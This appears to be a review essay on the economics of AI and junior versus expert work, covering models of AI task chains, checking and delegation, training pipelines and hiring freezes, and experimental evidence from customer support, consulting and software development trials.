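The same formula holds when AI does juniors' tasks, until the checking rule applies instead. The span is narrowest, at 3.25, when *z* = 0.5. Juniors here start at 0.41, so AI that does their tasks raises *z* towards 0.5 and the span narrows first, while AI that assists them lowers *z* and the span widens from the start. A firm whose juniors started above 0.5 would see the reverse, so the same firm can't see an early narrowing in all four cases. The exception is AI that answers for experts. If it is only just good enough to be worth adopting, the span always drops, because less knowledgeable juniors generate a lot of AI-guided work to check.

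### Checking several steps at once

Tasks often consist of steps that depend on each other. For example, a data scientist fetches data, analyses it and drafts a report. If AI does all three steps, a person might check only the report. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) calls a run of AI steps with one check at the end an "AI chain".

If the AI succeeds at step *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, and failures are independent, it completes a chain of *m* steps with the product of those probabilities. A person checks the last output, which takes time *c*, and the AI tries again until it succeeds:

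$$\text{expected human time} = \frac{c}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_m}.$$

Demirer and colleagues give this example:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, steps 1 and 2 cost less by hand and only step 3 costs less with AI, at 4/0.9 = 4.4, for a total of 35.4. Having the AI do all three steps as a chain lowers the total to 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. The AI therefore does step 2, even though it fails at that step 70% of the time, because giving the step to a person would break the chain.

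The order of steps can therefore matter as much as their number. Suppose a job has two steps that need 8 by hand or 6 to check, at which AI succeeds 70% of the time, and two more like step 2 above. If the two kinds alternate, people do everything, for a total of 28. If the first two are adjacent, AI does both with one check, and the total falls to 24.2. Exposure scores that count how many tasks AI can do would be the same for both arrangements. Chains also help explain why gradual progress in AI can lead to sudden reorganisation, since a longer chain becomes worthwhile only once AI passes a reliability threshold.

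The saving in the three-step example comes mostly from never checking step 1, which would take 25 on its own. The example assumes that a final check that takes 4 will reveal any mistake made in that step. This seems a demanding assumption for, say, a polished report built on the wrong data. If a check that reliably caught mistakes in all three steps took more than 9.1, the chain would take more than the 35.4 it replaces.

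Demirer and colleagues tested the theory on 13,482 steps in business processes and on the tasks of more than 850 US occupations, using records of what people do with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. AI use clustered in neighbouring steps, and among similar steps, those whose neighbours involved AI were more likely to involve it too. This is decent evidence that a step's neighbours affect whether people use AI for it, but weaker evidence that people skip the intermediate checks, because the records don't show where in a workflow anyone checked the output. Another limitation is that a language model supplied the order of tasks within occupations, although AI use clustered similarly in the business processes, whose order came from practitioners.

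Chains imply something different about skill than Xu and colleagues' model does. The worker needs only enough skill to check the final step, so AI could lower the skill requirement while doing the juniors' work. The effect on job boundaries is less clear. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a worker's wage reflects all the skills the job needs, and passing work to someone else takes time. Suppose one task needs skill 3, time 1 and a hand-off time of 3, and the next needs skill 1, time 2 and a hand-off time of 0.5. Two workers cost 3 × (1 + 3) + 1 × (2 + 0.5) = 14.5. One worker doing both tasks needs both skills but avoids the first hand-off, and costs (3 + 1) × (1 + 2 + 0.5) = 14. If AI cuts the skill needed for the first task to 1, two workers become cheaper, at 6.5 against 7. If it also cuts the time for that task to 0.2, one worker is cheaper again, at 5.4 against 5.7.

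### The value of the steps that people keep

The idea that one bad step can spoil everything goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor on its main implication, that making one link in a chain more reliable raises the value of improving the others. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb add that people can spend the time automation saves them on the tasks they still do.

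Suppose a job has two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it, and the value of the output is the two qualities multiplied. Someone who splits the day evenly produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine takes over one task at quality 0.4, worse than the person's 0.5, the person can spend all day on the other and output rises to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise labour income, and that the usual exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other this way. But the person's strong position depends on the machine being unable to do the remaining task. If a free machine could do both tasks at quality 0.9, it would produce 0.81 alone, and a person who did one of them perfectly would add only 0.09.

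### How carefully people choose to check

In the models so far, people check as much as the firm wants. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) instead lets the worker decide whether to use AI and how carefully to check it. Checking more carefully catches more errors, with diminishing returns, but takes more effort. The worker weighs that effort against their own stake in getting the task right, which is smaller than the firm's.

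In the paper's numerical example, workers succeed at 75% of tasks by hand and the AI succeeds at 65%. A worker for whom a task takes 1 unit of effort by hand will do everything by hand if they would catch 40% of the AI's errors at full effort. If they would catch 42%, they give every task to the AI and check each result fairly carefully. This small difference has such a large effect because the value of delegating is proportional to how much the worker delegates, so if it is worthwhile to delegate one task, it is worthwhile to delegate them all.

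The worker who switches catches about 35% of the AI's errors in practice and completes 74% of tasks correctly, which is slightly worse for the firm. The firm starts to benefit only when the worker could catch about 44% of errors at full effort. The firm can lose more when workers are slower. If manual work takes 2 units of effort, a worker who could catch less than 25% of errors gives every task to the AI and checks none of its work, so their success rate falls from 75% to 65%. The worker is still better off, because they value the saved effort more than the lost successes.

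A better AI can increase unchecked delegation and lower workers' success rates. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, poor checkers among the faster workers also switch from working by hand to delegating without checks, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Huang and colleagues find that paying people directly for checking reduces the problem, provided the employer can observe the checking.

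The switch is sharp partly because of the model's assumptions. If delegation becomes progressively more troublesome as people delegate a larger share of their tasks, some people delegate only part of their work and the switch becomes gradual, but the losses from poor checking remain. Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician reading chest X-rays, but this shows only that the model can be fitted. Of 38 cases, the clinician got 17 entirely right alone and 15 with AI, while the AI alone got 14. The estimate of the clinician's checking ability therefore depends on the one-case difference between the clinician with AI and the AI alone.

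### When checking everything is worth it

Xu and colleagues assume that juniors check every output and catch every error. Under these assumptions, a firm would save junior time even with an AI that was wrong almost 75% of the time. Few firms would want to rely on such an AI, since real checkers miss some errors.

The assumption that firms check everything holds only if errors do a lot of damage. In the example with 30% coverage, a junior earns 0.34 per period, so checking and fixing an average AI task costs about 0.16. If 10% of outputs are wrong, checking them all is worthwhile only if an undetected error does damage worth more than 1.6 solved tasks. At an error rate of 1%, the damage has to exceed about 14 solved tasks. A sensible firm would therefore check less as AI improved, except where mistakes are disastrous, and would need fewer juniors than the model predicts. Xu and colleagues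 also cite a model by Bastani and Cachon in which motivating people to stay alert can become more expensive as errors become rarer.

### Whether juniors can check what they could not do

The assumption about how juniors' knowledge affects checking matters more than any other for the skill they need. Suppose juniors could check any AI output in the same time, whatever their knowledge, and asked an expert whenever they found an error they couldn't fix. With AI covering 60% of tasks, the firm would then want juniors at knowledge level 0.06 instead of 0.60. It would need 22.7 experts instead of 20, but its wage bill would be a fifth lower. Even at 30% coverage, the firm would slightly prefer juniors who knew almost nothing.

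Xu and colleagues' prediction that automation raises the bar for juniors holds only where checking the work requires nearly as much knowledge as doing it. The difference in knowledge required probably varies a great deal between tasks. A beginner can see whether a program passes its tests, but may not notice that a legal memo has overlooked an important case. Huang and colleagues treat checking and doing as separate abilities, which seems more accurate, although they don't model how people acquire either.

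### Errors that depend on difficulty

Xu and colleagues apply one error rate to every task the AI covers. In an extension, the rate falls as AI becomes more capable, and the skill changes keep the same directions. The rate still doesn't vary between easy and hard tasks. But as long as juniors catch every error, hiring depends only on the average error rate across tasks. For example, if the error rate were a third of each task's difficulty, it would average 10% across tasks with difficulty up to 0.6, and the firm would hire the same people as with a uniform 10% rate.

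Patterns in the errors matter more for chains. The cost formula assumes each attempt is independent of earlier ones, so in the three-step example the AI needs about four tries. If the AI fails because it can't do a particular case, trying again wastes time. A firm that tried the chain once and, if it failed, went back to the old arrangement would spend about 4 + 0.74 × 35.4 = 30. That is less than the 35.4 under the old arrangement, but much more than the 15.6 the formula gives.

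A task's difficulty matters most when checking is imperfect. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on AI for harder and less predictable tasks, even where it is less accurate, and check less carefully under time pressure or heavy mental load. If errors rise in proportion to difficulty, a checker who skipped the hardest third of the AI's tasks would miss 56% of its errors.

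## Models of how juniors become experts

Most experts learned by doing junior work, so a firm that automates this work may lose its supply of future experts. In the 100-task example, an AI at 0.8 that escalates straight to experts leaves the firm with 5 experts and no juniors, so no one is being trained to replace the experts when they retire.

A firm can still have enough experts after cutting junior jobs. Suppose that 10% of experts and 20% of juniors leave each year, and that each junior who stays has a 5% chance per year of becoming an expert. If the firm had 100 juniors and 10 experts before AI, it produced 100 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 4 new experts a year and needed only 1. It could therefore cut 75 juniors and still replace the experts who leave. But before the cut, the other three new experts could work elsewhere each year, so a cut that does this firm no harm may leave other employers short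 of experts.

### The long-run ratio of juniors to seniors

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model firms with a fixed number of tasks, which they can give to juniors or seniors. Nobody escalates anything in this model. Seniors do the same tasks as juniors, only faster. Let *J* and *S* be the numbers of juniors and seniors, *d*ⱼ and *d*ₛ the shares of each who leave every year, and *q* the learning rate, which is a junior's yearly chance of acquiring a senior's skills. Next year's seniors are those who stay plus the juniors who have learned enough:

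$$S_{t+1} = (1-d_S)\,S_t + q\,(1-d_J)\,J_t.$$

In the long run the numbers stop changing, so arrivals must equal departures:

$$q\,(1-d_J)\,J = d_S\,S, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{J}{S} = \frac{d_S}{(1-d_J)\,q}.$$

If seniors exit at a rate of 0.1 and juniors at 0.2, a learning rate of 0.05 results in 2.5 juniors per senior. Raising the learning rate to 0.15 lowers the ratio to 0.83, and the firm changes from a pyramid into what consultants call a diamond.

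Productivity doesn't appear in the formula because the formula only covers people coming and going. Productivity affects how many people the firm needs, but not the ratio of juniors to seniors. Suppose there are 450 tasks a year, and a junior completes 1 and a senior 2. The firm then has 250 juniors and 100 seniors. If AI lets each senior complete 3, the firm eventually has 205 juniors and 82 seniors, 18% fewer of each. If AI instead triples the learning rate to 0.15, the number of juniors falls further, to 132, while the number of seniors rises to 159.

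### Hiring freezes and the lost cohort

A productivity gain can still temporarily hurt juniors much more than seniors. When each senior can complete 3 tasks instead of 2, the 100 existing seniors complete 300 of the 450 tasks. That leaves work for 150 juniors, down from 250. The firm will eventually want 205, but junior employment recovers only as seniors leave.

The recovery is slow, and in this example there are still only about 2 juniors per senior three years later. Friebel and colleagues find that the ratio of junior to senior job postings fell in US technology and finance after 2022. They lean towards faster learning as the explanation, because only faster learning changes the ratio permanently in their model. But with a recovery this slow, a few years of data aren't enough to distinguish a permanent change from a long hiring freeze.

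Hiring can also alternate between freezes and surges. If a freeze is severe, few juniors learn, and the firm soon runs short of seniors. It then hires many juniors to do the missing seniors' work, and once they qualify, it has too many seniors again. The table shows one of the paper's simulations, with 100 tasks, in which AI raises a senior's output from 1.4 to 2.42 tasks and barely changes a junior's.

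| Period | Juniors | Seniors | Juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 43 | 41 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 41 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 40 | 24 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 26 | 30 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 31 | 28 | 1.10 |
| Long run | 30 | 29 | 1.04 |

The "lost cohort" is the group that enters the job market in period 1, when the number of junior jobs falls from 43 to one. One period later, there are 40. In a version of the model where juniors and seniors complement each other, the few people hired during the freeze are lucky, because they qualify as seniors when seniors are scarce and well paid.

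Hiring swings up and down only if one senior does the work of more than (1 − *d*ₛ)/(*q*(1 − *d*ⱼ)) juniors. At the yearly rates above, the threshold is 22.5 juniors, which seems far too high for most jobs. The simulation produces swings because it uses much higher rates, with 41% of seniors leaving and 79% of juniors qualifying each period. A 10% yearly exit rate compounds to 41% over five years, so each period probably represents several years. Swings therefore seem most likely in professions where a whole intake qualifies together after long training.

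In the basic model, no firm gains by hiring juniors through the freeze to train them for the future, because it can always hire seniors from elsewhere. Friebel and colleagues also consider seniors who are more productive in the firm that trained them. Even then, the future benefit of an extra junior is worth less than the junior's wage. The freeze depends on the amount of work staying fixed. If lower costs attract enough new customers, new firms enter and have to hire juniors, because there are no spare seniors. The cycle then starts with a boom, and the freeze comes later.

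### Learning from weaker experts

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) focuses on whom juniors learn from. In the June 2026 version of the model, a junior who works for an expert acquires exactly that expert's skill. The skill is tacit, meaning nobody can write it down and people have to learn it on the job.

Each expert can run one project, which needs *k* juniors. There are as many juniors as experts, so if *k* is above 1, only the best 1/*k* of experts get a team. Everyone in the next generation learns from one of these experts, so skill rises over time. If the best experts are far enough ahead of the rest, skill keeps rising by a factor of *k*^θ each generation, where θ measures how far ahead they are.

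Automation lowers *k*. Ide's illustrative example sets θ to 0.5 and assumes that machines are twice as productive as juniors at the newly automated tasks. When *k* falls from 1.7 to 1.2, growth per period falls from √1.7 − 1 = 30% to √1.2 − 1 = 10%. The discount factor suggests that a period is ten years. Output first jumps by 68%, partly because the machines are better and partly because the displaced juniors allow less skilled experts to start projects. After three periods output is the same as it would have been without the automation, and after four it is 16% lower.

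Nobody is unemployed in this example, but the displaced juniors learn from weaker experts and later have less to pass on. Entry-level employment could therefore look healthy while training got worse.

Experts and juniors accept this outcome because the most juniors can offer for training is to work for nothing. Many would gladly pay more for a place with a top expert, but they have no savings and can't borrow against a skill that no lender could repossess. The expert therefore ignores any value the training has beyond what juniors can offer, and automates the job if a machine gets more done today than a junior would.

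With the same numbers and almost free machines, automation lowers the total discounted income of all generations by about 18%. This figure is very sensitive to the discount rate. Ide's example uses 4% a year, and at 4.6% the loss disappears.

The October 2025 version of Ide's paper roughly estimated that automating 5% of entry-level work in the United States would lower annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would lower it by 0.35 points. In the second case, output would be 14% lower by 2100, despite a one-off gain of 7% from adopting AI. Ide assumed that 65% of growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge, and halving that share would shrink the 0.35-point reduction to about 0.08 points. Ide has since dropped these estimates from the main text.

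The result can also reverse if automation frees enough of the top experts' time. If *k* fell from 1.7 to 1.2, these experts would need to run 42% more projects to train as many people as before. Ide finds that AI that creates new tasks for juniors raises both output and growth.

### When juniors can borrow

Automating junior work can reduce long-run output even if juniors can borrow freely. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models people choosing between work that needs no experience and a career with a junior and a senior stage. Automation lowers junior pay and raises senior pay. Suppose juniors earn 0.4 and seniors 0.6, and machines then do junior work for 10% less. Junior pay falls to 0.36 and senior pay rises to 0.644. Total pay over the career rises slightly, but more of it comes later. If later income is worth two thirds as much as income now, the value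 of the career falls from 0.80 to 0.79.

So fewer people choose the career, although those who give it up would have produced more over their lifetimes by staying. Output rises if the cost savings from automation are large, but falls if they are too small to make up for this loss. Asriyan and colleagues point out that preventing the loss would still hurt people who are already senior when automation arrives, because they get the higher senior pay without having had the lower junior pay.

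### Paying for training with useful work

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, also assume that juniors can offer only their work in exchange for training, and they ask when training one is still worthwhile for an expert. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. That income covers the cost of training before the associate can leave. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has less work to offer in exchange for training.

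A simplified version of the bargain shows how this works. Someone fully trained produces *X* a year, and people discount the future at rate *r*. The junior works unpaid for *T* years and can quit at any time, taking along whatever they have learned. To keep the junior from leaving early, the expert has to teach gradually, so that at time *t* the junior can produce no more than *X*e^(−*r*(*T*−*t*)). The expert's total discounted gain is then

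$$T\,X\,e^{-rT}, \quad \text{which is largest at} \quad T = \frac{1}{r}.$$

With training of that length, the junior starts out producing *X*/e, or about 37% of what a fully trained person produces.

AI interferes with this plan only if it can already do more than such a beginner. Garicano and Rayo define the expertise leverage ratio as the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, taking on a junior is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, the junior has to start at roughly the AI's level, *a*, which leaves less to teach and shortens training to ln(*X*/*a*)/*r*.

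At a discount rate of 10%, training lasts 10 years before AI. If a trained person produces 200 and the AI produces 100, training shortens to 6.9 years and the expert's gain falls by only 6%. If the AI produces 170 instead, training lasts 1.6 years and the gain falls by 62%. Juniors who still get a place benefit because they qualify sooner. But if the gain no longer covers the cost of teaching, the expert stops taking juniors.

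AI can also make trained people more productive. If the same AI raised a trained person's output from 200 to 500, the ratio would be 2.9 and training would last 10 years again. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between the floor AI sets and the ceiling a trained person can reach.

### When juniors keep the work but learn less from it

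Juniors may also keep their jobs but learn less because AI does the difficult thinking for them. Suppose this halves the learning rate in Friebel and colleagues' model, from 0.05 to 0.025, and leaves productivity unchanged. The long-run ratio doubles to 5 juniors per senior. With 450 tasks, the firm would have 321 juniors, up from 250, and 64 seniors, down from 100. Employment records would show more junior jobs while expertise was declining.

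Automation reduces the number of training places that experts offer, and juniors might also want fewer of them. In the October 2025 version of the paper, Ide finds that co-pilot AI helps experts who failed to learn enough early in their careers. Juniors therefore lose less by not learning and have less reason to seek out hands-on training.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the worry to AI, which learns partly from records of human practice. If every firm relied on a shared model and left others to train juniors, the only people still practising would be the AI vendor's contractors and those who work without AI. The paper argues that AI can generate its own practice where answers are easy to check, but not in work that depends on judgement and gets slow, ambiguous feedback.

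### Why a shortage of experts might not happen

AI may teach juniors faster than experts do. This challenges the assumption of a fixed learning rate, and Ide's assumption that people acquire tacit skill only by working with an expert. If AI tripled the learning rate, the firm with 450 tasks would end up with 59% more seniors, despite having far fewer juniors. Learning should be measured by what people can do on their own afterwards. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of AI in cancer diagnosis, distinguishes this from how well they do with AI's help. Faster teaching is less useful in Garicano and Rayo's model, where experts deliberately hold back knowledge. An AI that taught juniors directly would avoid this problem, but it would also leave the experts with less to offer them.

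Firms may decide to pay for training themselves rather than recover the cost through juniors' work. The usual objection, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, is that a rival can hire people once they are trained. Kellogg Insight suggests that trainees could agree to lower pay for some years after training, or that governments could provide grants or loans. These arrangements would directly address the problem in Ide's model, but they would help much less in Asriyan and colleagues' model, where output can fall even though juniors can already borrow.

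Juniors whom one firm turns away may train at another. In Ide's model they do, but growth still slows because the other firms' experts are weaker. Training elsewhere therefore avoids the loss only if it matters little whom a junior learns from. Ide cites Paul Oyer's study of economists who graduated when academic jobs were scarce. They started at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research productivity. The real loss is probably smaller than in the model, because juniors don't copy their mentors as exactly as the model assumes.

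The assumption that the future will need human experts may also be wrong, because AI may overtake them before a shortage arrives. Garicano describes a case in which autonomous AI surpasses nearly everyone and people contribute nothing. Less capable AI might also prevent a shortage by making the remaining experts more productive. If 10% of experts leave each year and nobody replaces them, 59% remain after five years and 35% after ten. But if AI raised the output of each remaining expert by 11% a year, their total output would stay the same.

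Ide doubts that human expertise would become entirely obsolete, because people would still need judgement to tell when AI's output is reliable. If checking the work takes nearly as much knowledge as doing it, as Xu and colleagues assume, someone still has to train the people who check it. If firms stop training juniors because they expect AI to take over the work, and it doesn't, they will wait years for the next experts to qualify.

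## Experiments on who gains from AI assistance

If an AI adviser can solve tasks up to difficulty 0.8, a junior who can solve tasks up to 0.4 alone will solve twice as many by following its advice, a junior at 0.6 will solve a third more, and an expert above 0.8 will gain nothing. Early experiments with AI assistants found roughly this pattern, which Ide and Talamàs's model also predicts for co-pilots. The evidence on AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves, is harder to interpret because much of it shows how well skilled people do with agents but not how well they would have done alone.

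### Customer support with an early assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers who answered technical questions by chat at a large business-software company. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions, so members of the same team got access at different times, which let the researchers compare workers with and without the assistant.

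The AI assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15%, from an average of about 2. The least skilled fifth of workers improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change on this measure. Resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly among the most skilled. The gains also depended on experience, separately from skill. Workers in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues per hour, while those with over a year in the job gained nothing.

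Managers chose who got access first, so they might have favoured people who were about to improve anyway. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar or larger gains when they used the date the assistant reached a worker's team, and workers the company picked at random for a small pilot improved by a similar amount. The result seems reliable for this company, although the AI was far weaker than today's.

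New workers with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues per hour after two months, a rate that those without it took eight to ten months to reach. Some of that difference is the AI's direct help, which would disappear if the company withdrew the tool. To find out how much workers had learned, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at software outages, when the assistant stopped making suggestions for minutes or hours. Chats during outages were still 15% to 25% shorter than chats before the workers had access. Workers showed little improvement during an outage one month after adoption and much more during one after three months, as we would expect if they were learning gradually.

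Only workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start sped up during outages, so ordinary experience probably doesn't explain the gain. However, workers who chose to follow the AI may also have been more eager to learn. The estimates are noisy because outages were rare. They also measure only how long a chat took, so they can't show whether workers solved as many problems without the AI.

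### Writing, consulting and law in 2023

In most of the first experiments with ChatGPT and GPT-4, less skilled people gained the most. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that Noy and Zhang found large time savings in professional writing, concentrated among the less skilled. Choi and Schwarcz found that AI helped weaker law students most on an exam.

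Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. According to *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), an unsigned guide to this research, below-average consultants improved by 43% and the rest by 17%. But on a task chosen to be just beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

When the AI can do a task alone, a narrower performance gap between novices and experts may reveal little about their skill. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that novices' gains on simple tasks may reflect "passive pasting", in which workers submit the AI's output unchanged. Workers who paste the same answer get the same score, whatever they know. On more complex tasks, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether less or more skilled workers gain most.

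### A larger support trial, in which the best workers did worse

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 5,940 support workers at Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in early 2024. The workers handled about 2.56 million chats. About half of them got an assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen models, that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Access shortened the average chat by only 1.1% and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It did not change how often customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues point out that company rules fixed which solutions workers could offer, so the AI could improve the conversation without improving the outcome.

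They then sorted workers into fifths by their customer ratings before the trial:

| Earlier rating | Time to identify the problem | Length of chat | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.6% | −5.9% | +0.81 |
| Second | −11.0% | no clear change | +0.19 |
| Third | −11.5% | −2.3% | +0.08 |
| Fourth | −7.4% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Highest fifth | −4.0% | no clear change | −0.28 |

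Everyone in the trial had less than a year's tenure, so the top fifth were talented newcomers, not veterans. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted how these workers handled several chats at once. They consider blind trust in the AI an unlikely cause because the top fifth used it least, in 18% of their chats compared with 39% for the bottom fifth.

The losses at the top may be smaller than they appear in the table. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant in every chat would make top workers 8.6% slower to respond. At their actual rate of use, the slowdown comes to about 1.6%, or 3 seconds in an average chat, which seems far too little to explain a loss of 0.28 points.

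Regression to the mean could account for some of the rest. A month of bad or good luck can put workers in the bottom or top fifth, and both groups would tend to move back towards the average even without AI. Comparing them with control workers in the same fifth removes this effect, but only if the analysis allows each fifth its own trend over time. Ni and colleagues' equation for the whole sample has one shared trend. If they also used one trend for all the fifths, the estimates would exaggerate both the gains at the bottom and the losses at the top. There is some reason to worry about this, because the five rating effects average about 0.16 (counting the fourth as zero), nearly four times the effect for the whole sample. Unequal numbers of working days in each fifth could explain part of that difference.

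The trial is good evidence that the assistant helped on average, and fairly good evidence that weaker workers saved more time. I put less weight on its finding that AI harms the best workers, though the small fall in quality that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found gives it some support.

### Coding assistants and METR's trials

The first well-known software trial gave some programmers GitHub Copilot for a single task, writing a web server in JavaScript. They finished 55.8% faster than those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%. Cui, Demirer and colleagues later combined three trials of a coding assistant in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. The trials covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer, according to MIT Sloan. Developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, but the standard error was 10.3 points,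 so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, got a very different result in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on real tasks in open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

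This result shows that an expert can lose time overall by using AI. That could not happen in the simple model, where asking the AI takes no time and a person ignores bad advice. The result doesn't contradict the idea that novices gain most, since METR tested no novices.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI saved the most time, so the real gain was probably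 larger.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, since the developers had some idea of where AI would help and could have withheld those tasks.

Asking people directly avoids the problem of missing tasks, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them, which is a worse problem. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates for how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew how far developers in the first trial had misjudged their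 speed.

Results differ this much across programming research. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled 16 estimates and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations. The true effects varied between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.47. If they follow a normal distribution, AI lowers productivity in roughly a quarter of the settings researchers might study. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, found no clear consensus on how a developer's experience changes the effect. It found somewhat more consistent evidence that AI helps less as tasks get more complex.

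### Agents that do the work themselves

When a worker supervises an AI agent, the benefit can occur in tasks the agent doesn't handle. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on Taobao in August 2024 with 647 support workers and 680,676 chats. In the treatment group, an agent handled standard chats, which made up less than 10% of the total, while a worker watched and took over when necessary. Workers in the control group handled all chats themselves.

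The standard chats got shorter, but customers rated them substantially lower. Service improved in the other chats because workers switched away from them less often. Across both kinds of chat, service got faster without a material change in quality. Firms would hope for this result from co-worker AI, which frees people to concentrate on harder cases. The main results are averages, so they don't show whether experienced or new workers made better use of the freed time.

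*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared a coding agent with an ordinary chatbot among 59 computer-science students, from undergraduates to doctoral students. The students with the agent got more done but understood their code less well. Their earlier programming skill also made less difference to their results, so in the short run the agent narrowed the gap between strong and weak students, as older assistants had. When the students then had to extend the code, their poorer understanding made that harder, a drawback that a trial ending after the first task would have missed.

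*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject using either a language model or traditional materials, assigned at random. Those with AI did better on average. Skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little or even did worse. Giving participants conceptual maps of the subject reduced the differences, so it seems an employer could build at least part of the skill into a standard procedure.

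Usage records suggest that expertise matters with agents too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. The agent did more work per instruction for people who showed more expertise. *Who the Agent Rewards* reports that 15% of novices' sessions reached verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for people with intermediate or expert knowledge.

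The guide concludes from this that assistants narrow the gap between novices and experts while agents widen it, but the figures don't show who gained more. Suppose that without the agent, novices would have succeeded 2% of the time and experts 25%. Then the agent added 13 points for novices and only 3 to 8 for the others, even though experts still did better. The measure of expertise is also somewhat circular. Anthropic rated people by how they worked in the session, including how precisely they gave instructions and whether they caught the agent's mistakes, and we would expect people who do these things well to succeed more often. A senior engineer asking about an unfamiliar programming language could count as a novice.

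Data from Cursor have a similar limitation. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter article, describes a study of Cursor's decision to make its agent the default way of generating code. Weekly code merges rose by 39% at 24 organisations with access, relative to 8 without, and developers did not undo more of the changes later. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code about 6% more often, whereas less experienced developers had accepted more from older autocomplete tools. The higher acceptance rate could mean that experienced developers give better instructions, or just that they ask for things the agent can do.

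Agents raise the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a May 2026 paper by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, compares more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools at different times. The cumulative increase in saved code changes grew from 40% to 140% to 180% over successive generations of tools, the last being autonomous agents. With agents, the increase was only 50% for the number of projects and 30% for releases. Someone still has to decide what to build, review it and put it together, and a trial that counted only code changes would not measure this work, which often falls to senior people.

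### Why novices usually gain more, and when they might not

One explanation is that AI passes on what experts know. The evidence is strongest in customer support. The developer of the GPT-3 assistant gave extra weight to top performers' chats when training it, and low-skilled workers began to write more like high-skilled ones after they got access. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, where workers had little practice but the AI had enough examples to learn from. The improvement during outages suggests that workers retained some of this knowledge.

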